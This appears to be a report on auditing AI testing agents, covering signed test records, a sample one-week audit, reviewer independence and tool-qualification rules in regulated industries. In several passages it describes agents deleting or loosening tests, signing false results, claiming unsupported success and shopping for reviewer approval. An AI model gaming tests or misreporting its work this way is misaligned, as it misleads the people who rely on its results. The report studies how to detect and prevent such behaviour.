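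To record test runs, a team can use in-toto, an open-source framework for signed records of how software was built and checked. Clausner (2024) explains that in-toto's tools can wrap an existing command and produce a record tied to particular files. The test-result record has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a web address, and the names of tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. It has no separate field for skipped or deleted tests, so an auditor would have to notice that a test's name is missing. Xygeni's *Attestation format* lists a separate in-toto record type for system events during a step, and this record might include the commands that were run.

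A valid signature shows that someone with the key produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show whether the tests were any good. If the agent can run the signing command on any file it chooses, it can get a valid signature on a false result.

The runner needs testing too. The experiment in *Who Verifies the Builder?* initially counted 323 of the verifiers' tests as invalid, 282 of them because the runner called tests that needed input values without supplying any. One of the building agents pointed this out when it rejected the resulting failures. The defect caused false alarms, but a runner that treated such tests as passed would have caused false passes. A simple precaution is to include in every run one test that must pass and one that must fail, and to discard the run if either gives the wrong result.

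### An audit of one week

Suppose the shop's agent completed 400 test runs last week and every run passed. The auditor has the full record and takes five steps.

| Step | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the lists of tests at the start and end of the week | Deleted and skipped tests | Tests that still run but check less |
| Review every removed or changed assertion | An exact value loosened to "truthy", or 80 changed to 72 | New tests with a wrong expected result, and stale tests |
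| Rerun a random sample in a clean environment | Passes that depended on leftover data, another code version or an altered runner | Faulty tests, which pass again |
| Compare summaries with raw logs | Tests that never ran, and commands the agent didn't mention | Accurate summaries of weak tests |
| Look for unexplained changes in state | Extra charges, altered records and abandoned storage | Data that the agent only read |

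#### Test lists

An auditor who looks only at the total number of tests can miss deletions. Suppose the suite for an online shop grew from 1,200 tests to 1,206. Comparing the test names before and after shows that the agent added 14 tests and deleted eight. Seven of the deleted tests covered gift cards, which the shop no longer sells. The eighth checked that the shop refuses an expired payment card, and no pull request explains why it was deleted. The auditor restores that test and runs it.

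#### Assertions

The auditor should review every removed or changed assertion, since a sample could easily miss the one that matters. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps and removed 101 assertion lines from existing files. At that rate, 400 runs would produce about 80 removed lines, which would take under three hours to review at two minutes each. The estimate is rough, because those agents were building software on tasks that called for new tests, and an agent that mainly repairs old tests would probably change more assertions.

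The reviewer can accept the change from 80 to 72 within seconds if the record links it to an approved change in the discount threshold.

#### Reruns

For each sampled run, the auditor rebuilds the recorded environment, runs the same tests on the same code, and compares the new result with the old one. If the record is too incomplete to rebuild a run, the auditor should report that as a finding.

A small sample can miss a rare problem. If eight of the 400 passes depended on leftover data, a random sample of 40 has a 57% chance of including at least one of them. Even if all 40 pass again, the auditor can be 95% confident only that no more than 27 of the 400 are bad. If four were bad, the auditor would need to rerun about 210 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. It may be simpler for a server to rerun all the week's tests and for people to investigate only the results that differ.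 Some of those differences will come from flaky tests, which several more reruns should expose.

#### Summaries

A program can check the simplest claims in all 400 summaries, such as whether a test command appears in the log before the agent reports a pass. A model can compare the rest with the logs, but how well it does depends heavily on its instructions. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find any unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 60% of them. Their detector, which guides the same model through known kinds of error, caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct.

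In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports were claims of completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial work. But checking only the summaries that claim complete success would not shorten the auditor's list, because every summary of a passing run claims success.

#### State

If the organization compares its test systems before and after each run, the auditor only has to read the unexpected differences and find out who explained them. The auditor should also search the production system's access logs for connections from the test environment. There should be none, and the testing agent doesn't control the system that produces these logs.

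All five steps could find no problems even though a test wrongly requires a $100 order to cost $100. If the agent wrote that test a month ago, its name and assertion did not change during the week, and it passes every rerun. Someone has to compare the test with the shop's rule to find the error.

### Does a second agent count as independent?

Companies often separate duties so that the employee who requests a payment can't also approve it. Similarly, one agent can write the tests and another review them, but both may make the same mistake if they share a model, a specification or the code.

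#### Sharing the code or the conversation

A reviewer that has seen the faulty code, or continues the conversation that produced it, tends to repeat the code's faults, as in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. On one set of exercises, tests written from deliberately vague or poorly formatted descriptions, without the code, detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code.

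*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 trials in which agents submitted incorrect engineering calculations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared an unchecked assumption or error. For instance, Kimi K3 misunderstood a material property and made the same mistake in both its program and its expected results. Its tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks.

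A verifier that starts fresh can help even if it uses the same model as the builder. *Who Verifies the Builder?* compared the tests that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote while building three small services with tests that a fresh copy of the model wrote as a verifier. The verifier worked first from the specification alone and then with the code. Its tests detected 95.4% of 46 seeded faults on average, compared with 85.1% for the builder's tests. Most of the faults were easy enough that both sets of tests detected them equally often.

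When GPT-5.5 was the verifier, detection was 85.1%, no better than with the builder's own tests. This is weak evidence against using a second company's model, because the experiment tried only one pair of models and GPT-5.5 used little more than half as many tokens as the Claude verifier. The builder's programs were also correct in every run, so the experiment couldn't test whether a different model would catch a requirement the builder had misunderstood, which is where a different model should help most.

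#### Sharing the specification

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program. In the new experiment, coding agents using models from several companies wrote 48 acceptable versions in three programming languages. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

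Many of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but several agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the agent or the programming language did not reliably prevent the mistake. Two other conditions caused problems because the specification was ambiguous.

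Combining versions still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs to 131 when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among every possible group of three. But a single bad program caused more than half of the failures among individual versions. Voting easily overrules one bad program, but it can't correct an error that most of the versions in a group share.

#### Sharing a model, or just similar training

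In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect with 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Failures also coincided more on unusual inputs, such as values at the limit of what a problem allows, where a team most needs a second check.

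Most of the models in that study were small or old, but stronger models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more of their errors than inaccurate ones did, and that models from the same developer shared more than models from different developers. In forecasting, a different kind of task, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The correlation between people's errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The models included GPT-4o, which is now well out of date.

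A second agent is worth having as a reviewer, but a team shouldn't treat its approval as independent confirmation. It also matters who controls the reviewer. *Who Verifies the Builder?* recommends that the building agent should not start, configure or stop the reviewer, and that the reviewer's objective should not depend on the building agent's success. Using another company's model as the reviewer helps little if the building agent can keep requesting reviews until it gets an approval.

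*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a fuzzer, an ordinary program that feeds other software unusual inputs and watches for crashes, doesn't rely on a model's expectations. A fuzzer wouldn't find the shop's discount fault, because the function doesn't crash at $100. To catch that fault, the most useful division of work is to have one agent write tests from the discount rule without seeing the code, a server run them, and a person who knows the rule approve the expected prices.

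### What existing rules ask of testing tools

Regulated industries faced a similar problem long before language models, because any automated test tool can miss a fault. What their rules require mostly depends on what would happen if the tool were wrong and whether anything else would catch the error.

#### Aircraft

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330 covers the tools developers use on that software. Both date from 2011. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), they are an acceptable way to show compliance but not the only one.

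Tool qualification means producing evidence that a tool works well enough for a team to rely on it. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out five levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on the tool's possible effect and on the software's own level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. The table gives an unofficial interpretation of how that scheme applies to a testing agent.

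| What the agent does | Possible effect | Level A software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs tests and judges the results | It could miss a fault | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Does the same, and the team drops another check as a result | It could miss a fault that the other check would have caught | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Also repairs the code that goes into the aircraft | It could insert a fault | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |

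An agent that can change the product to make a test pass must meet much stricter requirements than one that only tests. A team can avoid the stricter requirements by removing the agent's permission to change the product.

*FTP 1055 Rev 3*, an informational paper from an aviation software forum, explains that a tool needs no qualification if somebody verifies its output independently. For a test tool, that verification includes confirming the work the tool replaced, so glancing at the final report would not be enough.

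Qualifying a language model directly would be difficult. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a conventional verification tool, lists what DO-330 requires, including a statement of what the tool should do, a verification plan, a process for handling defects and strict version control. Even that tool may need a new qualification for each release that changes its capabilities. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) adds that a team can reuse a qualification without further work only if the tool's version, requirements and operating environment, among other things, stay the same. A hosted model that its vendor updates every few months would rarely meet those conditions. It is more practical to have people review the tests the agent writes and have a qualified conventional runner execute them.

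#### Cars

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, a manufacturer decides whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error into a safety-related system or let one go undetected. If so, it rates how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that error. The two assessments give a tool confidence level from TCL1 to TCL3. TCL1 requires no qualification, but for TCL2 and TCL3 the manufacturer needs evidence such as a validation of the tool or a record of successful use.

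If an agent's testing is the only check on a braking function, the agent would probably be rated TCL3. The same agent could be rated TCL1 if a later, independent test would very probably catch what it missed. As in aviation, the rating depends on both the tool and how the company uses it.

#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software that manufacturers use to produce medical devices or manage their quality, such as a program that controls an assembly line. It recommends basing the amount of testing on risk. The guidance replaced a version issued five months earlier. Craven (2025), in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*, reported that the earlier version did not address some concerns about validating certain kinds of software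 and tools.

#### Have regulators addressed language-model agents?

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, has come closest, in a paper for a September conference. The paper applies the established principle to AI-based tools in general. A tool might not need qualification if people verify its output fully and independently. If an organization relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

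EASA's formal proposal of November 2025 covers machine learning but leaves generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA's separate concept paper now includes large language models, according to an unofficial guide by mefby. In the United States, the FAA's AI roadmap recommends treating AI as a tool and assigning responsibility clearly. None of this amounts to a procedure for qualifying a testing agent.

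Record-keeping rules also differ by field. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that cybersecurity rules for vehicles require end-to-end traceability of software, while power systems, robotics and communication networks have no equivalent requirement for agents.

### Would the records cancel the savings?

A fair objection to an audit like the one above is that it uses up the time companies hoped to save with testing agents. Somebody has to review 80 assertions, investigate reruns that give different results, and ask colleagues about odd changes in the database. A small team might reasonably prefer to write a smaller set of tests by hand and understand all of them.

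Computers do most of the work in an audit. The server can produce the record, compare the lists of tests and repeat the runs unattended. In the one-week example, reviewing assertions takes less than half a minute per run. Independent verification in *Who Verifies the Builder?* used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens for each small service.

Skipping the checks also creates work later. When users in Yang and colleagues' study challenged a false claim, resolving it took 4.3 further messages from the user on average, and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent activity. These figures don't include false claims that nobody noticed.

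People can also spend more effort where the risk is higher. IPN's *FDA's New Guidance on Computer Software Assurance* describes the FDA's 2025 version as aiming to avoid too much testing and documentation of low-risk functions, so that companies can concentrate on the critical ones. The shop could have a person review every changed assertion for payments and discounts, but only a sample of those for page colour and layout.

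It is hard to decide which runs are low-risk. A change to a promotional banner can be risky if the banner calls the same discount function as the checkout, or if the agent testing it has a login to the order database. The shop should therefore rate each run by the code it touches and the systems it can reach. It should also keep the full record of low-risk runs for at least a few months, because a customer may complain long after the run and the shop cannot recreate logs that were never saved.
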